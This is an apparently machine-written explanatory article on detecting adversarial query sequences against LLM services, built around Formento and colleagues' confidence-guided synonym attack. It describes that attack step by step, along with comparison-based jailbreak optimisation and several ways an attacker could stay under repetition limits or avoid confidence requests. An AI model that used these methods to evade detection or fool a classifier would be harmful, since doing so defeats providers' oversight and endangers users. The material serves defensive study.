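# Rule-based detection of suspicious user intent from query patterns in LLM services

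## Why a series of queries can reveal an attack that no single query shows

A company that offers a large language model as a service can see every query its users send, including the text and settings. Standard safety checks judge each query separately, by whether its text looks harmful. Some attacks pass these checks easily because each query is an ordinary request, and only the way the queries relate to one another is suspicious. Rule-based detection is an attempt to catch these attacks by describing the suspicious relation in a rule and searching the query log for matches.

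*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) proposes three such rules as a possible defence against the attack it introduces. The attacker takes a text that a model classifies correctly, such as a film review, and swaps words for synonyms, keeping the swaps that lower the model's stated confidence, until the model gives the wrong label. The query log would contain a couple of dozen versions of one review, none of them suspicious on its own.

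### Black-box access and the need to keep asking

How much of an attack appears in the provider's log depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage, and can do so on a private machine where the provider never sees the work. A black-box attacker can't make that calculation and has to use trial and error, sending queries and reading the answers.

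An attacker's trial and error produces near-duplicate queries, which differ by a few words or characters or say almost the same thing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why this happens in attacks on image classifiers. The attack moves in small steps, so each candidate is close to the one before. When the service returns only a label, the attacker also has to sample many points around the current candidate to find a promising direction. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Although that is a small number for a busy service, it is a lot of queries about the same thing.

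Attackers need fewer tries when the answers carry more information. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. (NIST classes score-based attacks as black-box, while Formento and colleagues count visible output probabilities as grey-box access.) Some services return log-probabilities, which are the model's scores for the tokens it produces, but many users see only text. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still ask the model how sure it is of its answer. This technique, called confidence elicitation, gives the attacker a rough substitute for the missing scores.

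An attacker can avoid repeatedly querying the real service by building a substitute model, finding a damaging input there, and submitting only that input to the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a sequence of queries cannot, by definition, detect an attack that involves no sequence. NIST notes that some attackers train the substitute on answers from the target. These attackers do leave queries in the log, but the queries are not necessarily near-duplicates.

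### Stateless and stateful checks

A stateful check judges each query in light of earlier ones, which a stateless check ignores. Chen and colleagues argued that earlier work had little reason to assume that a defence must be stateless, because a provider that hosts a model can keep a record of each user's queries.

Chen and colleagues' detector stores each user's queries for a limited time. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the most similar stored queries, takes the average distance to them, and flags the new query if that average falls below a threshold. A small neural network compares the queries, because rotating an image slightly can change nearly every pixel while leaving the picture the same to a human eye. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would be flagged if someone submitted them in random order. The provider then cancels the flagged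 account, so one can measure how difficult an attack is by how many accounts it uses up. This work covered only small colour images, so it does not show how well the same idea works on text, where ordinary people often rephrase and resend their questions.

For language models, the better evidence that memory helps comes from a different kind of attack, decomposition, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of attack. One of its examples, taken from a threat report, involves fraudulent job applicants who asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

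Brown and colleagues first tested a stateless detector, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels prompts safe or unsafe. They measured its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60 on the decomposed prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries and gave the detector up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the detector, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a version of Llama-Guard fine-tuned on examples of the attack, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can reason over a history. An attacker could still increase false alarms considerably by padding the history with innocent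 queries.

Remembering earlier queries may also help a detector avoid flagging some legitimate users. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes another stateful defence, cites the benchmark CASE-Bench as showing that stateless checks both miss malicious intent spread over harmless-looking queries and flag complicated but legitimate multi-step requests.

These results support stateful checks in general more than a search for near-duplicates in particular. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes someone who asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale marketplaces. Together, the questions could serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets, but they share almost no wording or subject, so a similarity rule would not link them. The paper's defence therefore trains its own model to group queries by shared purpose before classifying them.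 The evidence of a distillation campaign, which collects a model's answers on a large scale to train another model without permission, also lies in the collection of requests rather than in any single one.

### Measuring similarity, and measuring the detector

To find near-duplicates, a program must calculate how similar two texts are. It usually does this by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "Is this film review positive?" and "Is this movie review positive?" should get nearly the same list, and a request for a soup recipe should get a very different one.

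Cosine similarity then measures the closeness of two embeddings. As Google's machine-learning course defines it, it is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from a common origin:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

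Three further numbers measure how well a detector performs, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, 10 of which are running attacks, and a detector flags 8 of those 10 along with 100 harmless accounts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless units that the detector flags | 100 of 9,990, or about 1% |
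| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are attacks | 8 of 108, or about 7% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flagged accounts have done nothing wrong, because harmless accounts so heavily outnumber harmful ones. Whether the rate applies per query or per account also matters. If the 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues aimed for held per query on a text service, a harmless user who sent 1,000 queries could expect about one flag.

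All three numbers change with the threshold. According to Google's course, a stricter threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase missed cases, so improving precision often lowers recall, and vice versa. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of attacks" therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much harmless activity it flags.

### The three rules

Formento and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. The rules appear in an appendix on future work, under the heading "Defense by Intent", as three questions about the user. Restated as conditions, they are:

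1. The user sends the same query many times with small changes.
2. The user explicitly asks the model for its confidence.
3. The confidence values that the model returns fall over time.

The original wording of the first of these is "small semantic similarities between queries", which evidently should say *differences*. Taken literally, it describes queries with little meaning in common. But the same sentence describes a user who repeats one query and is "likely adding minor input perturbations", and the attack in the paper counts as successful only if the altered text stays close in meaning to the original.

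The third rule is also worded a little oddly. It refers to confidence "on some tokens" without specifying which ones, although the attack in the paper relies on the model's confidence in its predicted label. The reasoning behind the rule is clear enough, since a steady fall in confidence could mean that someone is optimising against the model.

The second rule can be stateless, because a request for confidence is visible in a single query, but the first and third must be stateful, because repetition and falling confidence appear only across queries. A confidence-guided attack, which edits an input step by step and keeps the edits that lower the model's stated confidence, should in principle trigger all three rules. An attacker who uses only labels never asks for confidence, so only the first rule could catch that attack.

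Formento and colleagues considered stopping the model from stating its confidence, adding noise to the values, or deliberately making them unreliable, but thought that none of these may be viable. They did not want to halt research into making models better at expressing uncertainty, and a stated confidence is useful to, say, a doctor deciding how far to trust a suggested diagnosis. Monitoring how people use the feature keeps it available to legitimate users. They also suggest training models on the altered texts so that the alterations stop working.

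The paper proposes the three rules but does not test them. Its experiments measure how well the attack works, not how often a rule would catch it or how many ordinary users a rule would flag. The passage also does not specify a similarity measure, a number of repetitions, a time window, or a way of combining the rules, so an operator would have to choose these before using them.

### A pattern is not an intent

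"Defense by Intent" is a somewhat generous name, because the rules can only find patterns in a log. The intent behind a pattern has to be inferred, and that inference may be wrong.

The researchers also tested their attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface. They sent many slightly altered versions of the same texts, asked for the model's confidence each time, and kept the versions that lowered it. If OpenAI had been running the three rules, the researchers' account would probably have triggered all of them. A criminal using their published code on the same texts would have left much the same record. The two cases differ in who sent the queries, with whose permission, and for what purpose, but the queries don't show any of this.

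Providers have run into the same difficulty in computer security. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone responsibly fixing software or someone planning a break-in, and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have caused friction for people working in good faith. OpenAI's response relies partly on information beyond the text of the request. Its Daybreak programme gives approved users access for "lawful, authorized cybersecurity work", and its policy treats dual-use activity as abuse when the user has malicious intent or lacks proper authorization. A provider can check authorization at least sometimes, but cannot establish it from a similarity score.

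So a match with the rules is better treated as a reason to look again than as a finding about the user. How much weight it deserves depends on how often harmless users produce the same pattern, an empirical question the proposal leaves open.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes down. For example, an operator might flag any account that sends ten queries within an hour with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (the numbers are invented). A trained classifier instead learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases.

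Anyone can see why a fixed rule fired, which helps when a user complains, and the operator can change the rule quickly. But a rule that looks for the word "confidence" will miss "how sure are you, out of ten?" and will flag a teenager who asks how to gain confidence at parties. This is presumably why Formento and colleagues suggest that the second rule "could be implemented as a classifier", although they do not build one. A classifier can learn many phrasings of the same request, but it needs suitable examples, and its mistakes are harder to explain. In the decomposition study, fine-tuning Llama-Guard on the attack it would face raised its AUC on single prompts from 0.60 to 0.76. Brown and colleagues describe these conditions as favourable to the defender, yet many harmful prompts were still hard to tell from harmless ones.

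In practice, rule-based and learned detection overlap. A near-duplicate rule that uses embeddings depends on a trained model to produce them, and only the final threshold is strictly a rule. Chen and colleagues' image detector also combined a learned measure of similarity with a fixed threshold. An operator can read the threshold in the settings, but whether two differently worded questions count as the same query depends on what the embedding model has learned.

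## The confidence-guided attack and the trace it leaves

Formento and colleagues wrote the three rules with one attack in mind. How that attack searches determines what a provider could find in its log. The attacker tries one synonym at a time and keeps a swap only if it lowers the model's stated confidence in the original label. The search ends when the label flips or there are no words left to try. Computer scientists call this hill climbing because the search takes small steps that each improve the result.

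The attack sends two prompts for each version of the text. The first asks for several guesses at the label, 20 for film reviews and news stories and 6 for yes/no questions. The second repeats those guesses and asks the model to rate each one on a five-word scale from Highest to Lowest. The attacker's program converts the ratings to points, from 5 for Highest down to 1 for Lowest, and a label's score is its share of all the points. For example, if the model gives four guesses of "yes" rated High and two of "no" rated Low, "yes" gets 16 of the 20 points, a score of 0.80, leaving out some small constants in the formula.

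The provider never receives that score. Its log holds lists of words like High and Medium, which a rule that looks for falling confidence would first have to turn into numbers. A simpler version of the attack, which asks for one number between 0 and 1, would be easier to follow in a log, but it succeeded on 25.9% of yes/no questions, compared with 45.7% for the word-based version.

The program replaces up to five randomly chosen words with synonyms from a ready-made list and discards any version whose meaning is too far from the original. The minimum angular similarity is 0.84, which by the usual definition corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88. The attacker needs this limit because changing the label of a text with a different meaning would prove nothing. But the limit also keeps the versions similar enough for a near-duplicate rule to link them.

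In the threat model that Formento and colleagues presented at ICLR, the model and the confidence prompts stay fixed and the attacker controls only the input text. An application built this way requests the model's confidence for every user, so the second rule would match every user, or none if it checked only what users type. The rule can single out an attacker only where users write their own prompts.

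### Success rates on two small models

Formento and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models from 2024, using 500 texts in each test. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news stories by topic, and answering yes/no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether humans would die out without chlorophyll.

The main baseline was SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the labels. It works in the opposite direction, first changing so many words that the label flips and then restoring as many of the originals as it can. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

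| Task | Success, confidence-guided | Success, SSPAttack | Reported queries per success, confidence-guided | Reported queries per success, SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 19.7% | 9.7% | 26 | 83 |
| News topics | 30.7% | 26.7% | 42 | 153 |
| Yes/no reasoning | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11 | 20 |

The success rates exclude texts that the model got wrong before the attack. LLaMA-3-8B initially answered only about 60% of the yes/no questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so many of its correct answers were presumably easy to change. This makes the high success rate on those questions less impressive. On Mistral-7B, the confidence-guided attack succeeded 17.9%, 38.3% and 39.3% of the time, again more often than SSPAttack on every task.

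Both models are several generations old by late 2026, so the attack's success rates against them are now mostly of historical interest. The query counts are still more relevant because they depend partly on the search procedure, which an attacker can use on any model.

### How many queries the provider would receive

The reported query counts probably understate how many calls the service would receive, because they seem to count texts tried, not calls made. Formento and colleagues define a query as a model call, and the attack makes two calls for each version of a text. Two of their results don't fit that definition. Another baseline, Self-Fool, asks the model to write an altered text and then makes a second call to test it, up to 20 times. That should come to about 40 calls, but the paper reports about 21. In a separate run of the main attack, with five words and one synonym for each, the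 average for news stories was 5.7. The original and five altered versions make six texts, which would take twelve calls.

On that reading, a successful attack would send the provider about 51 queries for film reviews, 85 for news and 22 for yes/no questions, though an attacker could lower these counts by merging the two prompts. SSPAttack does not need confidence ratings, so its counts of 83 for film reviews and 153 for news need not double. This narrows the gap between the two attacks, and for yes/no questions the confidence-guided attack no longer saves any queries.

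These averages also cover only successful attacks, whereas a log would include the failures. Over all attempts on film reviews, the confidence-guided attack tried about 22 versions of each text and SSPAttack about 11. The figures imply that SSPAttack's failed attempts stopped after three or four queries. Dividing by the success rates gives nearly the same number of versions per success, about 110 for the confidence-guided attack and 114 for SSPAttack. The running times fit these counts poorly, since SSPAttack took 23 hours and the confidence-guided attack 17.5, so SSPAttack's counts may be incomplete.

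Whether the more efficient attack leaves a shorter trace therefore depends on what the operator counts. For film reviews, a rule that counts versions of the same text would find an average of about 26 in a successful confidence-guided attack and 83 in a successful SSPAttack run. The average successful SSPAttack run would exceed a limit of 50 versions, but the average confidence-guided run would not. A rule that counts everything an account sends might barely distinguish the two attacks.

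An attacker can also shorten the trace by settling for fewer successes. In smaller runs on LLaMA-3-8B with one synonym per word, a success took fewer than six texts on average, and the attack flipped 8% to 13% of labels. With 50 synonyms per word, it flipped 31% to 62%, but a success took 36 to 130 texts. An attacker who has thousands of texts and needs only a few to work could stay below almost any repetition limit.

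An attacker can avoid requesting confidence by asking the same question 20 times and counting the answers, which also gives an estimate of how sure the model is. The second rule would not detect this. Formento and colleagues consider the method impractical because every version would need 20 calls. By the counts above, one successful attack on a film review would take about 500 queries. Most would be exact repeats, which are about the easiest pattern to find in a log.

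Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put the relation between information and effort into a formula. Let I be the number of bits of useful information that one answer gives the attacker, and ε the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. The number of queries N then has a lower limit:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits in total. At hypothetical rates of 0.1 and 0.2 bits per answer, that takes at least 66 and 33 queries, respectively.

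Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relation on seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the model's numerical scores, and a few dozen when the attacker could read its full reasoning. The inverse relation held for attacks that adapted to each answer, but not for attacks that sent paraphrases without using the answers. The experiments covered jailbreaks, the extraction of hidden instructions and the recovery of deleted knowledge. They did not measure stated confidence, though there is no obvious reason it would be an exception. If it isn't, making a model's confidence more informative to honest users also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, which leaves fewer queries for a repetition rule to count.

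### A film review in the log

Formento and colleagues follow one review as its label changes from positive to negative. The original calls the film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The table lists the swaps the attack kept and what each rule would find. The score is for the wrong label, "negative", so a rising score means falling confidence in "positive".

| Swap kept | Label | Score for "negative" | Near-duplicate rule | Confidence-request rule | Falling-confidence rule |
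|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Positive | 0.13 | Nothing to compare | Match | Starting value |
| "refreshingly" to "blithely" | Positive | 0.33 | One word changed | Match | Fall |
| "look" to "heed" | Negative | 0.78 | Two words changed | Match | Fall, and the label flips |
| "fanciful" to "awesome" | Negative | 0.94 | Three words changed | Match | Fall |
| "humor" to "fun" | Negative | 0.97 | Four words changed | Match | Small fall |
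| "serious" to "deeply" | Negative | 0.97 | Five words changed | Match | No change |

The researchers let the search continue after the flip. An attacker would normally stop at the second swap, leaving only the first three rows.

A real log would also contain the versions that the attacker tried and dropped, which the table omits. With ten synonyms for each word, even an attacker who happened to start with the right two words could send 20 altered versions and keep only two. The extra versions produce more matches for the confidence-request rule and also for the near-duplicate rule, since each differs from the others by only a word or two.

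The falling-confidence rule would have to work with a noisy log, because the two falls that matter would lie among many values that moved slightly or rose. The rule would also have to follow one label throughout. After the flip, the model's confidence in the answer it gives rises from 0.78 to 0.97, so a rule that tracked whichever label the model chose would record an increase. The main tests used settings that make a model answer nearly the same way each time, but many services allow more variation, and stated confidence can then change between identical queries.

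The example is also imperfect evidence of the model's error. "Refreshingly" was the most plainly approving word in the sentence, so a reader might reasonably be less sure that the review is positive without it. A critic also would not write "a blithely serious heed at young women". Across the successful film-review attacks, average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 70 to 111. A stateless check for odd wording might therefore catch some of these texts, along with many genuine but badly written reviews.

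### Larger and newer models

Formento and colleagues also attacked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with up to 20 synonyms per word. The attack flipped 14.6% of the labels on film reviews (about 42 reported queries per success), 9.2% on news stories (about 82) and 29.7% on yes/no questions (about 21). SSPAttack flipped 5.3%, 1.1% and 20.0%, respectively. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 100 texts per task.

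A more thorough version of the confidence-guided attack, which tried more words and 50 synonyms for each, reached 28.4% on film reviews and 14.8% on news. It needed a reported 108 and 412 queries per success, respectively, so at least in this test the attacker needed more queries against the stronger model. This version also begins by deleting each word in turn to find which matter most. This would appear in a log as a run of copies of one text, each missing a different word.

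Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) later improved the attack on small models in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* by combining two ways of replacing words and asking for confidence under several differently worded prompts. The success rate on LLaMA-3-8B rose to 33.9% for film reviews, 36.0% for news and 77.0% for yes/no questions. On two other small models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 12% to 44%.

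The paper says the method needs fewer queries but gives no counts, and asking for confidence in several ways seems to require more. Chen, Tang and Chen also found that rewording the request can change the stated confidence a lot without changing the label. An operator who compares values from differently worded requests could therefore mistake the effect of the rewording for a successful edit.

On newer models, an attacker may do better by asking for comparisons than for a confidence score. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) followed an attack on an image and asked the model at each step how confident it was that the picture showed a dog. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles images, mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to reveal small improvements. The researchers report the same behaviour in commercial models.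 The attack worked better when they showed the model the current input beside a slightly altered one, asked which was closer to the attacker's goal, kept the one it chose and repeated the process.

With a limit of 1,000 queries, this method alone made GPT-5 mini misjudge 35.1% of 57 test images and Claude Opus 4 misjudge 26.3%. Zhang and colleagues also used it to attempt jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries. It succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4.1 mini, after an average of 5 queries, and on 40% with Claude Sonnet 4, after an average of 79. The counts were low partly because the attack started from a strong template from earlier research. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, starting from random text instead raised the average from 12.5 queries to 28 and cut the success rate from 100% to 78%.

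Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. That holds within the Qwen family, where the attack's success rate on images rose from 21.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 47.4% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The pattern is less clear among the commercial models, since the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to fool than Claude Opus 4. None of the papers discussed here tests a model released in 2026.

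The comparison attack would get past two of the three rules as written, because it need not mention confidence and returns no series of values that could fall. It still produces near-duplicates, which are unusually visible because a single query contains two almost identical inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for many similar queries in sequence, but they did not test this. A jailbreak that takes five queries would give such a detector very little to find.

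### Attacks on the stated confidence itself

The falling-confidence rule assumes that a successful attack lowers the model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how far an attacker can lower it in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacks altered questions with synonyms, typos, and swapped or missing words to lower the confidence, whether or not the answer changed. They ran the main tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from each of three datasets.

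An attack that made random word-level changes lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points where it worked. It took about nine rounds, though a round is not necessarily one query. A synonym attack worked on 29.3%. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, two attacks lowered confidence on 38% and 47% of questions, by 11 to 12 points. Each of these attacks targeted confidence but failed to lower it on more than half of the questions. Confidence also started lower and was easier to reduce when the application asked the model to rate each step of its reasoning.

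Attacks with other aims give the rule even less to detect. Obadinma and Zhu tested adversarial versions of film reviews that other researchers had written to cause wrong labels. They found that accuracy suffered, but average confidence fell by at most 5%.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for strings of words that lower confidence when added to a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. On Llama-3-8B, the best strings lowered confidence by about 10 points on average, while random words lowered it by 0.3 points. Finding a string takes many queries, but an attacker can then reuse it indefinitely. The repeated queries appear only in the log of the account that ran the search, and a search on a private copy of an open model like Llama leaves no such log.

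## Detecting near-duplicate queries

The first of the three rules looks for repeated near-duplicate queries, but Formento and colleagues leave the method open. Researchers who protect image classifiers have already worked out most of a method. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical defence has a feature extractor, which converts each query into a form that a program can compare, along with a store of earlier queries and a threshold. For a language model, the procedure for each new query would be:

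1. Choose whose earlier queries to search: those of the session, the account or all users.
2. Convert the query into a comparable form, such as an embedding.
3. Find the most similar earlier queries.
4. Count each one whose similarity passes a threshold as a match.
5. Flag the account if there are enough matches within a set period or number of queries.

These steps are easy to program, but the settings are harder to choose because ordinary users also send near-duplicates, sometimes far more than an attacker would.

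### Origins in image classification

Chen and colleagues' detector flags an image if its average distance to the most similar stored images is too small. Let E(q) be the embedding of the new query q, let x₁ to xₖ be the k stored queries nearest to it, and let the double bars mean straight-line distance. The average is then:

d(q) = (‖E(q) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(q) − E(xₖ)‖) / k

In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) give an example with k = 3 and ten queries, a to j. The detector stores a, b and c without testing them. When d arrives, it averages d's distances to a, b and c. If the average is below the threshold, the detector flags the user and empties the store, so the next query it can test is h. Otherwise, it keeps all four queries and compares e with the nearest three. Ten queries can therefore produce at most two flags.

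Averaging a query's distances to its neighbours protects users who repeat a query once from being flagged. Suppose the system flags any query whose average distance is below 0.5 (an invented threshold). A query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its three neighbours has an average of 0.3 and is flagged. A query that exactly repeats one stored query but is 1.2 and 1.5 away from the other two has an average of 0.9 and passes.

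Chen and colleagues used k = 50 and tested two attacks that see only the model's predicted label. One needed about 325,200 queries per success and triggered 6,377 flags, and the other needed about 14,720 and triggered 288. With k = 50, the detector can raise at most one flag per 51 queries, so it flagged both attacks about as often as it could.

They then tried to evade their own detector by altering each image before submitting it, for example by changing the brightness. The best method used a neural network trained to change an image a lot without changing its label. It succeeded in 76% of attempts and raised 97 flags on average, or one per 138 queries. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels would have raised only 12. This is good evidence for comparing embeddings, at least for images.

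Text attacks are too short for these settings. A detector with k = 50 cannot flag anything before the 51st query, but by the count in the previous section, a successful confidence-guided attack sends only about 51 queries for a film review and 22 for a yes/no question. A text detector would need a much smaller k, which would also make it more likely to flag people who repeat themselves.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) needs only one similar stored image to flag a query. It slides a small window along the image's pixel values and calculates a hash of each window, which is a short code that stays the same for identical data and changes completely after any edit. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image produces 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. A small edit affects only a few windows, so two versions of an image still share most of their fingerprint. Blacklight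 flags an image if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any stored image, whoever sent it.

Blacklight detected all five attacks in every run, across four image tasks. It usually needed 2 to 7 queries to detect an attack, although one slow attack took 19 to 48. When it rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

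Li and colleagues also shortened each recorded attack to ten queries, closer to the length of a text attack. Blacklight still caught 91% to 100% of three attacks, but only 48% and 31% of the other two. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later trained an image encoder for this task and detected more than 99% of seven attacks within five queries.

None of these three detectors has a published test on text. Li and colleagues left language to future work, although they borrowed the fingerprint idea from programs that detect plagiarism and spam in text.

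### Whose history to search

The smallest history to search for near-duplicates is the earlier queries in a single session. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a system that does this, although its purpose is to save money by reusing answers. It keeps up to 50 earlier queries per web page for five minutes and never compares one session with another, which protects privacy. An attacker could evade a session-based rule by opening a new session, and many programs that call a model directly have no sessions.

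Comparing queries with an account's history is harder to evade, and the history is still cheap to store. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost for an image service that allowed 1,800 queries a minute. A user who sent the maximum for 100 hours would produce 10.8 million embeddings. These would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices. Text embeddings are often several times longer, but few users send nearly that many queries.

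Blacklight and AdvQDet search all users' queries, which also catches an attacker who divides the work among several accounts. But this means comparing each person's queries with those of strangers, who often ask the same things. For an attack that needs only a few dozen queries, it seems sensible to start by comparing queries within each account.

### Comparing two texts

The simplest method is to hash the whole text. This is fast and finds exact repeats, but a single synonym defeats it.

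Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It works well against the confidence-guided attack, because any two versions of a text differ in five words or fewer, and an investigator can see which words changed. It works less well against an attacker who rewrites whole sentences.

MinHash lies between the two. It estimates how many short runs of words two texts share, without comparing them in full. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) used it to remove similar prompts from a collection of chats, with runs of five words and a minimum overlap of 0.7. Those settings would miss many short texts that differ by only a few swapped words. A 20-word review has 16 overlapping runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions share 11 of 21 distinct runs,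 an overlap of 0.52. With two-word runs the overlap would be 0.81, and in a 100-word text it would be 0.90 even with five-word runs.

Embeddings can link texts that share hardly any words, which is their main advantage over the other methods. They take more computation, and no one can tell from a score of 0.93 why two texts matched. None of the papers discussed here compares these methods on text attacks. An operator could reasonably use edit distance for small changes and embeddings for paraphrases.

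The operator also has to decide which part of the query to compare. A prompt for classifying a review may be mostly instructions, so if the operator embeds the whole prompt, two unrelated reviews with the same instructions may look like near-duplicates. Many chat applications also resend the whole conversation with each new message, so successive queries overlap almost completely even when the user has moved on to another question. Comparing only the newest message, without any fixed instructions, avoids both problems.

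### Setting a similarity threshold

For images, the threshold for near-duplicates can be set anywhere within a wide range. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack images were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. Text has no such gap, because a small change in wording can change the meaning completely and a large change can preserve it.

The best measurements come from semantic caches, which save money by reusing an old answer when a new query is similar enough to an earlier one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which score as highly similar but need different answers. They measured how often a cache would find a match at several cosine similarity thresholds, and how often the match would be wrong:

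| Threshold | Chat prompts matched | Chat prompts matched wrongly | Search queries matched | Search queries matched wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

All percentages are shares of total queries. The test sets contain many deliberate paraphrases, so the table doesn't measure how often real users repeat themselves. Even at the very strict threshold of 0.99, about one in eight matches between search queries was wrong, although Xin and Abouelseoud found that errors in the test labels exaggerate such figures. The two test sets also use different embedding models, so a threshold of 0.97 may not be equally strict in both.

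*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no similarity threshold can always separate rewordings from different questions. If a different question scores higher than a genuine rewording, any threshold low enough to admit the rewording also admits the different question. Earlier research cited in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) also found that the best threshold varies a lot from one stored query to another.

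Some matches that are errors for a cache are correct for a detector. A cache must never treat "pause" and "cancel" as equivalent, but an attacker might well try the same sentence with each word, and a detector should then link the two versions. The error rates above are therefore a poor guide to how many harmless users a detector would flag.

An operator also cannot copy the confidence-guided attack's limit of about 0.88, because the attack measures similarity with one embedding model, and another model would give different scores. A threshold slightly above the attacker's limit might still work, because the rule can compare the versions with one another, and two versions that differ by one word are probably closer to each other than to the original.

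### Chance matches in a long history

A threshold that rarely makes a mistake on one pair of queries can make many on a long history. Suppose two unrelated queries match with probability p. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that a new query matches at least one of n stored queries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take p = 0.0001, or one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The table shows the chance that a harmless query gets at least one, three or five false matches:

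| Stored queries | At least one match | At least three matches | At least five matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.015% | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.0% | 0.37% |

With 10,000 stored queries, a rule that reacts to a single match would flag most harmless queries. To flag only 0.1% of them, the operator would need the chance of a harmless query matching any given stored query to be about one in ten million. Searching all users' queries makes this much harder, since a busy service can receive 10,000 queries in minutes.

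The published false-positive rates for image detectors also depend on the length of the history. In their formal analysis, Li and colleagues define the rate as the chance that two harmless images match, which is p in the formula. They measured the rate in practice on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images, but note that a real service may receive millions a day. Chen and colleagues set their threshold as if a user had sent the entire training set of 50,000 images, so their 0.1% false-positive rate accounts for a history of that size but not a much larger one.

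Requiring several matches with the same query helps a great deal, as the table shows. The total number of matches across an account would be a bad measure, because a user who sends 1,000 unrelated queries creates 499,500 pairs, and at p = 0.0001 about 50 of those would match by chance.

Linking each query to more neighbours can also increase false positives. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that flagged 3.4% of harmless school maths questions when it linked each query to its nearest neighbour and 16.35% when it linked each query to its three nearest neighbours.

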